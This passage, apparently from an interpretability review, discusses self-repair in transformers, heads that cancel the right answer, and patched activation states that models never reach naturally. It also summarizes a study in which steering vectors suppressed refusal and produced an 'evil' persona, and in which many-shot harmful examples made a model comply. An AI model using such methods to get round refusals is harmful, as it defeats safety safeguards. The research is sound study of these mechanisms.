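Backup heads contribute more when other heads are removed. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues knocked out the three main name-copying heads, the contribution of one backup head in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of another in layer 11 rose from −0.36 to 0.24. However, three of the four backup heads that most resemble the main ones hardly changed. Each of these three had a negative interaction with the model as a whole, which suggested redundancy with the main heads. Only the joint knockout showed that the interaction was not due to such redundancy.

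### Self-repair

Backup heads are one form of self-repair, in which later components offset the damage from a knockout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in Chinchilla 7B using about 1,200 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. A component's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the answer's logit when every other component is held fixed.

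After the knockout, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. An earlier theory attributed this compensation to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but Google DeepMind had trained this model without dropout.

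McGrath and colleagues also point out that a knockout with no effect on the output has two possible explanations. Suppose the output is x + f, where x comes from the knocked-out component and f from a later one. If f always equals −x, the later component cancels x, so x never affects the output. If f is zero while x is present and supplies the same amount once x is removed, the intact model's output comes entirely from x. In both cases, the output is the same with and without x.

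Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. On average the repair was incomplete. It also varied widely between tokens. For the same head, it could be almost zero on one token and exceed the head's contribution on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

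Part of the repair doesn't come from any head or MLP layer. The final normalization divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a useful head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. They also found that a few MLP neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama 7B, a single neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where that head mattered most.

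The margin between "perro" and "cat" is much less sensitive to rescaling than a single logit, because the first term multiplies the margin instead of the logit. A margin of 3 nats rises by only 0.06 nats.

### Is compensation a reaction?

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they changed it in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much other components contributed:

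contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ measures how strongly the component responds to it. The responses were closer to a straight line than to the pattern expected of a backup that switches on only when the signal gets weak enough, which would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a γ clearly different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the signal. Lines fitted at three steps also predicted the steps in between reasonably well. So the opposing components were already working against the signal in the intact model, and weakening the signal weakened their opposition.

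The evidence covers one task and one answer position, but compensation proportional to the signal removed would make prompting and steering easier to compare. If a vector activates a head twice as strongly as the prompt does, knocking out the head removes twice the signal and triggers twice the compensation. Within the linear range, other components repair the same share of the loss in both cases, so dividing by the total effect is enough to correct for the compensation. The response leveled off beyond λ = −1, so dividing may not help when the steering vector is very long.

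Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response in their experiments to normalization, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. Much of this difference probably comes from what the two studies measured. Ahmad and colleagues scored the gap between "true" and "false" and mostly swapped activations between similar statements, which does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream.

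The amount of repair also varies with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026; a different Gupta from the one who compared training checkpoints) took six Pythia models and knocked out the heads that retrieve the right name in the indirect-object task. They matched the knockouts across models by the amount of direct effect removed. When this was 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model made up for all of it, while the 12-billion-parameter model's output still lost about 0.38 logits. Much of the repair in the small model came from copy-suppression heads, which look for the predicted word earlier in the text and lower its logit. The knockout weakened the prediction, so these heads suppressed it less. Results on compensation in a small model may therefore not apply to a large one.

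### Writers and cancellers

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, finds that some heads of the kind used to build function vectors suppress the right answer. Each prompt contained four pairs of digits, labeled A or B by a hidden rule (for example, A if the digits add up to more than 7), and a fifth pair for the model to label. Wang picked out heads whose output depended on the labels in the examples, then sorted them into writers, which support the right answer, and cancellers, which suppress it.

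Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of three Pythia models and two families of rules. In the smallest model, with one of the families, the changes in the log-odds of the right label were

| Heads removed | Change (nats) |
|---|---|
| Writers | −0.25 |
| Cancellers | +0.29 |
| Both | 0.00 |

A researcher who knocked out the whole group would conclude that these heads have nothing to do with the task. In all six settings, the joint effect was within 0.09 nats of the sum of the separate effects, so the two groups interact very little. The joint effect is misleading because the two groups' effects have opposite signs and cancel.

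The signs of the effects also matter when comparing lists of heads. When Wang ranked heads by the absolute size of their effects, the top 20 for one family of rules included 9 of the 14 cancellers and 1 of the 27 writers, summed over the three models. For the other family, the top 20 included 16 of 27 writers and 1 of 13 cancellers. If heads are ranked this way for a prompt and a vector, the two lists could overlap even if the shared heads push in opposite directions.

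A head's role can also change between tasks. One group of heads that acted as cancellers in the digit task supported the right answer when the same model produced antonyms, and removing the group lowered that answer's logit by 1.56 nats. However, the models had barely learned the digit rules, with accuracies of 55% to 61% on a two-way choice, and Wang didn't choose the heads by the usual function-vector method. It is too early to say how common cancellers are in tasks that models do well.

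### When the two routes compensate differently

Some compensating heads depend on text that is in the prompt but not in the steered run. A copy-suppression head can only suppress a word that appears in the text. If the examples contain the target answer, as they often do when the answers are labels, the head can suppress it in the prompted run but has no copy of it to attend to in a steered run on plain text. Most of Wang's cancellers drew their suppression from the examples and the query, and one drew almost all of it from the example labels. A function vector made from heads that raise the right answer would also tend to exclude the cancellers.

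In a hypothetical example, one head adds 4 nats to the target's margin in both the prompted and steered runs. In the prompted run, a later head cancels half of whatever the first head adds. The remaining components bring the total margin to 3 nats in each run.

| | Prompted | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| The head's direct effect | 4 | 4 |
| Suppression by a later head | −2 | 0 |
| All other components | 1 | −1 |
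| Margin | 3 | 3 |
| Margin with the head knocked out | 1 | −1 |

Knocking out the head reduces the margin by 2 nats in the prompted run and 4 nats in the steered run. The head therefore looks twice as important for steering, even though it does exactly the same thing in both runs and their margins were equal before the knockout.

Normalization could produce a similar difference in the other direction. If a long steering vector is still in the stream at the last layer, it increases S, so the same head output adds less to the margin in the steered run.

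Compensation can also make separate routes look shared. Suppose the prompt works through head a, the vector works through head b, and a backup produces "perro" whenever a is inactive. If the inactive head a is copied from the steered run into the prompted run, "perro" remains the top prediction, and the two activations look interchangeable. The rescue score guards against this error because replacing a with its baseline version would do no damage either. Lists of important heads lack this safeguard, so a backup that compensates for both routes can appear in both lists when the researcher ranks heads by how much they matter after a knockout.

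Over a long response, a steered model may even correct itself in words. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models toward topics unrelated to the question, such as body positions during a question about probability. In 3.8% of its responses, Llama-3.3-70B stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and gave a better answer while the steering continued. It never did this in 7,892 unsteered responses. Much of this is a reaction to the text already written, since an unsteered model given an off-topic opening also corrected itself, and did so more often. A vector that steers toward what the user asked for would give the model less to correct, but the possibility of self-correction is another reason to feed both runs the same continuation.

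### Remedies and what they cost

The remedy that needs the least compute is to patch in both directions. For the 448 heads of GPT-J, this takes 898 forward passes for each prompt and route instead of 449. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the two directions to sort the connections in a circuit. Connections found only by noising behave like inputs to an AND gate, where every input is necessary. Those found only by denoising behave like inputs to an OR gate, where one input is enough, and these usually join backup paths. Connections found in both directions have additive effects. The sorting works only if the two searches are equally strict, because otherwise additive connections are misclassified.

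Patching components in groups can expose backups that single patches miss. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one. They found that knocking out the MLP in layer 1 reduced performance by 0.37 logits and knocking out the one in layer 2 reduced it by 0.52, but knocking out both reduced it by 1.11, more than the sum of the two. Choosing the groups is difficult because a circuit of 26 heads has a manageable 325 pairs but about 67 million subsets. A researcher therefore needs some idea of which heads do similar work before starting, and has to test writers and cancellers separately.

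Another option is to freeze the components that compensate. Gupta and colleagues knocked out the retrieval heads and held selected later heads at the outputs they had before the knockout.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Loss, nothing frozen | Loss, backup heads frozen | Loss, backup and copy-suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
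| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the knockout seemed to help slightly until the researchers froze both kinds of head. Nearly all the expected damage then appeared. In the 2.8B model, the loss with both frozen was twice the direct effect removed, so freezing did more than cancel the repair. The frozen heads keep sending outdated signals to later layers. Freezing can also stop later layers from using a component's output as they normally would. If a head passes "Spanish" to an MLP layer that writes "perro", freezing the MLP layer makes the head look useless.

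Freezing everything downstream of a knocked-out component leaves only its direct effect, because the frozen components can't compensate. Comparing the direct effect with the total effect is useful for late heads and MLP layers, where a large direct effect and a small total effect suggest that later components compensated for the knockout. The comparison is of little use for the layers just after the steering layer. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects and almost no direct effect, because they work through later components.

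Reporting the interaction for each component and route would be better than trying to eliminate it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend treating the interaction as a result in its own right, although they had the advantage of a circuit whose parts other researchers had already identified. The sign alone is ambiguous because the head that helps detect the repeated name and the head that pushes against the correct name both have positive interactions, for different reasons.

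In the toy network where the vector turns on only head a, the head has a pure indirect effect of 1 in both routes, with an interaction of −1 for the prompt and 0 for the vector. The equal pure effects show that head a can produce the same effect in either route. The interactions differ because only the prompt has a second head that can compensate for the loss of head a.

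## Patched states the model never reaches on its own

Copying a steered activation into a prompted run creates a state that neither run would reach on its own. Suppose the researcher replaces the prompted run's residual stream at the final arrow, after layer 14, with the steered run's. Later heads then attend to "casa" and "libro" with queries computed from the steered state. Those words were absent from the steered run, and the prompted run never had that state at the arrow. If the model answers "perro", it may have used the prompt's usual computation or a pathway that only this mixture activates.

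### Why mixtures leave the natural range

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose the natural states for one class fill a disk of radius r centered at the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the disk's edge. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2·r (about 1.41r) from the center and therefore outside the disk, even though both original states were natural.

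They also prove more generally that swapping coordinates between states in a set can produce a state outside the set unless it already contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. A convex set with this property must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Real activations are unlikely to have this shape, because their components depend on one another. For example, if one head usually writes "Spanish" strongly only when another writes it weakly, a swap can make both write it strongly at once.

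Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including adding a mean-difference vector, each put language models in states that were further from natural states than natural states were from one another. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid, because some departures from natural states have no effect on the computation.

### Harmless and harmful departures

The simplest harmless departure is a change v that the next weight matrix W maps to zero:

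W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

The same idea applies to the whole remaining network. If adding v to any natural state leaves the output unchanged, a departure along v is harmless. A departure can also be harmless because later layers use only part of the information in the state. For example, if the output depends only on whether a "Spanish" signal is positive, an unusually large positive signal gives the same result as an ordinary one.

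Patching can put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. Such a state can still show that a vector controls the output language, but it is much weaker evidence that the prompt controls the language in the same way.

A small network built by Grant and colleagues shows how an ordinary mean-difference vector can use a pathway that natural inputs never use. The network has three units:

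unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a score above zero means class A. Each class has two natural states. The mean of the A states minus the mean of the B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | h | Units 1, 2, 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
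| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The vector turns both B states into A. It changes the first entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural state, and the second through unit 1, which the first A state also uses. So a single steering vector could work through the normal pathway for one word and through one that natural states don't activate for another, and an average over words wouldn't reveal the difference.

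Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. This silences unit 3 and returns the first B state's score to zero, which they take as confirmation that the hidden pathway caused the switch. But both B states have the same nearest mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and its score is zero. The projection therefore also cancels the second switch, which never involved unit 3, so a patch can fail after projection without having used a hidden pathway.

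Some harmful departures have no visible effect until the context changes. An extended version of the network adds a third class, C, and a separate context signal. In this version, the first altered state gives A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. None of the natural states gives C at a signal of 0.8. Testing a patch on only one type of prompt can miss such effects.

### No prompt exactly matches a steered state

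A steered state is already unusual before any patching. The theorem in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* concerns a vector added at every token position, under three main assumptions:

- The activation function in the MLP layers is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point. GELU qualifies, but ReLU does not.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps.
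- The vector is a difference of means, with at least two prompts in each group.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the steered activation on one prompt equals the natural activation on another is zero. The proof uses the squared distance between the two activations, which is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, the weights that make it zero have total probability zero. So it is enough to find one choice of weights that makes the distance nonzero, and the proof constructs one for each pair of prompts.

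A researcher could choose a vector that makes the steered activations match the prompted ones at one token, but the two would almost surely differ at the next. For example, the vector computed from "dog" alone reproduces the prompted state exactly at the final arrow.

The paper's experiments used small instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, with at most about a billion parameters. One steering vector suppressed refusal and another produced an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each. To recover a prompt from its activations, a search algorithm tested every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the one whose activations matched, and moved on to the next position. It recovered every prompt from natural activations but failed at the first token every time the activations were steered. The closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which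 produced unsteered answers.

The search covered only prompts of the same length, so the paper also tried adding up to 64 examples of harmful questions with compliant answers. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model began to comply, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. The paper concludes that the examples and the vector work through different mechanisms. That may be true, but a long prefix probably changes the activations whatever it contains, and distance doesn't show which changes affect later layers.

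The theorem shows that exact equality is the wrong criterion for a shared mechanism. Its proof extends an earlier result that any two different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so even two paraphrases of "translate into Spanish" would fail the criterion. The theorem doesn't show that later layers process steered and prompted states differently, because the difference may not affect what those layers compute. It also sets no minimum size for the difference, which could be as small as one billionth. The theorem doesn't cover rounding on real hardware, although an experiment with a 4-bit model gave similar results.

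### The dispute over dormant directions

Replacing one direction within an activation mixes values from two runs inside a single component. Researchers often choose the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction whose patch changes the answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use.

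Their toy network copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so x reaches it only through the third. They call the first unit disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second dormant because it would affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the recipient has x = 1 and the donor has x = 5. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The variation in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, has activated the dormant second unit. The output is now 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the signal, but the third unit hasn't changed.

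One test for this in GPT-2 small used the task where the model reads about Mary and John and has to name the right person. The patch replaced information about the order of the names after layer 8's attention heads had written it. A fall of more than 100% in the logit difference means the patched model favors the other name on average.

| Patch at the last token in layer 8 | Fall in the logit difference |
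|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| Only the part that can affect the MLP layer's output | 13.5% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Only the part that the main name-copying heads read | 127.5% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part that has no effect by itself, while the residual stream direction works almost as well when that part is removed. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which contains everything earlier layers have written at a position. They also found an effective MLP direction after randomizing that layer's weights, which is good evidence that the trained layer didn't need to represent the order of the names for such a direction to work.

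Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that natural activations can vary in directions that later weights ignore, and that a useful direction may contain some of this variation. They show that the third unit in the toy network fails the same check even though it carries the signal. Keeping only the part that the output weights read reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

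This calculation leaves the remaining part shorter than length one. Patching along a direction normally requires rescaling it to length one, which makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the failure worse, but in the direct calculation it removes the failure. The false direction also passes the rescaled check, because the toy network's output weights read only one direction, which both patches share. So the toy network can't show whether the check works. GPT-2's MLP layer is a more useful test because its output matrix reads up to 768 directions.

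The reply's criticisms of the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failed search. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that shifting half of the margin is a lot for one component when several contribute. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it could easily have learned to return one answer. This objection doesn't apply to the GPT-2 name directions, which they tested on new names and sentences.

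Both papers accept that patches can combine directions in ways that natural inputs don't, but they disagree about what such a combination shows and how often it misleads researchers. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), which says that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

When comparing prompting and steering, whether the prompted model uses the pathway matters more than whether the pathway exists. Patching a component's whole activation avoids mixing directions from different runs within that component, but the patched activation can still form an unusual combination with activations elsewhere in the run.

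### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which successful patches used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by building hidden pathways into four models: two versions of Pythia, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, plus GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit becomes active only when its input exceeds the highest value found on any test prompt:

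activity = max(0, input along a chosen direction − threshold)

The model's normal decisions therefore stay the same, but a patch that pushes the state past the threshold activates the unit. Some pathways used new units, some pushed one existing neuron, and some spread the push over 64 neurons. The hardest version spread it over 128 neurons and kept each one within its normal range, so only the combination was unusual.

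Liu and Chen made 1,405,500 interventions in total, including those on unmodified models. They tested the planted pathways on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and choosing "is" or "are". An intervention succeeded if the model gave the donor's answer. They then switched off the planted pathway. If the answer changed back, the success had depended on the wrong mechanism.

With this information, they could test whether a wrong-mechanism success looks unusual at the patched layer. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success receives a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes are at distances of 2 and 5 from the natural states, and three genuine ones are at 3, 4 and 6. The wrong-mechanism success is further away in two of the six possible pairs (5 against 3 and 5 against 4), so the AUROC is 2/6,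 or 0.33. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect detection would give 1.

On the gender task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. Successful patches that used a hidden pathway were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small changes flip the answer, while genuine successes often needed larger ones. The result shows that a short distance isn't enough to trust a patch. It probably depends on how strong the researchers made the planted units, so it doesn't mean that short distances are suspicious in general.

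### Clamping later neurons

An alternative is to check whether the answer from a single patched run depends on unusual activity after the patch.

1. Run the model on many natural prompts and group the runs by answer.
2. For each answer, record the normal range of every MLP neuron being checked after the patched layer, at the final position. The range runs from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile.
3. Run the model with the patch and record its answer and margin.
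4. Repeat the patched run, but clamp the later neurons. Going through the layers in order, move any neuron outside its normal range for that answer to the nearest limit.
5. Subtract the clamped margin from the patched margin, divide by the median natural margin, and count any negative result as zero.

If the patched margin is 4, the clamped margin is 1 and the median natural margin is 3, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. A score of 1 means that unusual activity added as much support for the answer as a typical natural run has in total. A variant projects each layer's activations onto the pattern of variation among the 30 most similar natural runs with the same answer before applying the clamps.

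The table gives the range of AUROCs among successful interventions over all models and both tasks.

| Planted pathway | Distance at the patched site | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes single units outside their normal range | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Keeps every unit in range but makes the combination unusual | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the first row are partly due to the test's design, because clamping targets exactly the type of activity that those pathways produce. Clamping new units, whose normal value is always zero, nearly switches the planted pathway off. Unusual combinations are a fairer test, and clamping is unreliable on them. Projection helps in the Pythia models and on one of the Qwen tasks, but not on the gender task in Qwen or GPT-2.

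The search method matters too. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with pathways that push single units out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task got most of their margin from those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty for unusual later activity reduced this share to under 5%. A steering vector trained to make the target answers more likely doesn't copy the prompt's activations, but gradient descent could find similar shortcuts, so the vector may also need such a penalty.

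### How often this happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen ran the same interventions on the unmodified models to measure how common hidden pathways are, since planted pathways only show what a detector can find. They added the name task in three of these models. They counted the successes in which unusual activity supplied more than one typical margin. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in every model and task.

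They also barred DAS from using the direction it had found before and one or more of the main directions of natural variation, which should have made it more likely to use hidden pathways. In Pythia-6.9B, with one main direction excluded, the restricted search still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes crossed the threshold.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one or four main directions excluded, about 31% of the restricted search's successes crossed the threshold on the "is" or "are" task, and 12% to 14% did on the gender task. All of these cases came from patches at the final token after layer 20 of 28, where full and mean-difference patches produced none. The neurons involved are normally active but had left their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because they can't confirm the mechanism without a planted pathway to switch off, and compensation by later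 layers could distort the score.

These results are reassuring about ordinary patches, but the test can miss some wrong-mechanism successes. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of these successes when single units left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of units was unusual. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss a pathway through attention or another token.

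The mean-difference patches, the closest to steering, used coefficients of at most 5. Shih and colleagues' effective vectors were 26 and 77 times the median natural change, which is probably well outside that range, although the two measures aren't identical. Interaction effects can also grow with distance.

### Checking a prompted–steered patch

To apply clamping to translation, the researcher would take the normal ranges from many prompted runs that answer in Spanish, with runs that vary the words and include several paraphrases. Baseline runs are the wrong reference because the experiment tests whether the steered activation uses the prompt's mechanism.

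In the earlier worked example, the steered activation restored 2.7 of the 3 nats lost in the knockout, a rescue score of 0.9. If clamping all three runs to the prompted ranges gives margins of 2.9 for the intact run, 0 for the knockout and 0.6 for the patched run, the rescue score falls to 0.6/2.9, or 0.21. Most of the rescue then depended on activity that the prompt doesn't normally produce. A useful control is to clamp a run on a new paraphrase of the prompt. If its margin also falls sharply, the recorded ranges are too narrow.

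Clamping the steered run before any patching is also useful. If the steered run loses its preference for "perro" while the clamped prompted run keeps it, steering probably depends on a different pathway from the start. If only the patched run loses the preference, the mixture is the more likely cause.

No single check is enough, because each one can miss something or raise a false alarm.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss or get wrong |
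|---|---|---|
| Measure the distance from the steered activation to prompted activations | A very large or unusual change | Hidden pathways that need only a small change |
| Add the unusual part of the steered activation to natural runs | A departure that changes the output | Effects that need a different context or the rest of the patch |
| Move the steered activation toward natural ones and repeat the swap | A success that depends on the departure | It can also cancel a success that used the normal pathway |
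| Clamp later neurons to their prompted ranges | A success that depends on single neurons outside those ranges | Unusual combinations, attention and other positions |
| Repeat the swap with new words and prompt formats | Effects that appear only in some contexts | Any context the researcher doesn't try |
| Repeat the swap with a smaller coefficient | A pathway that needs a very strong vector | Pathways that a weak vector can activate |

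For the second check, Grant and colleagues find the natural activations closest to the altered one, estimate how they vary, and isolate the part of the altered activation that this variation can't explain. They classify that part as harmless if adding it to other natural activations leaves the output unchanged. They describe the method as an approximation. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, its AUROC among successful interventions ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

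A researcher who lowers the steering coefficient should also weaken the prompt so that the two runs still match. If swapping activations between them then fails, while swaps between equally weak paraphrases of the prompt still work, the original success may have depended on the size of the steering vector.
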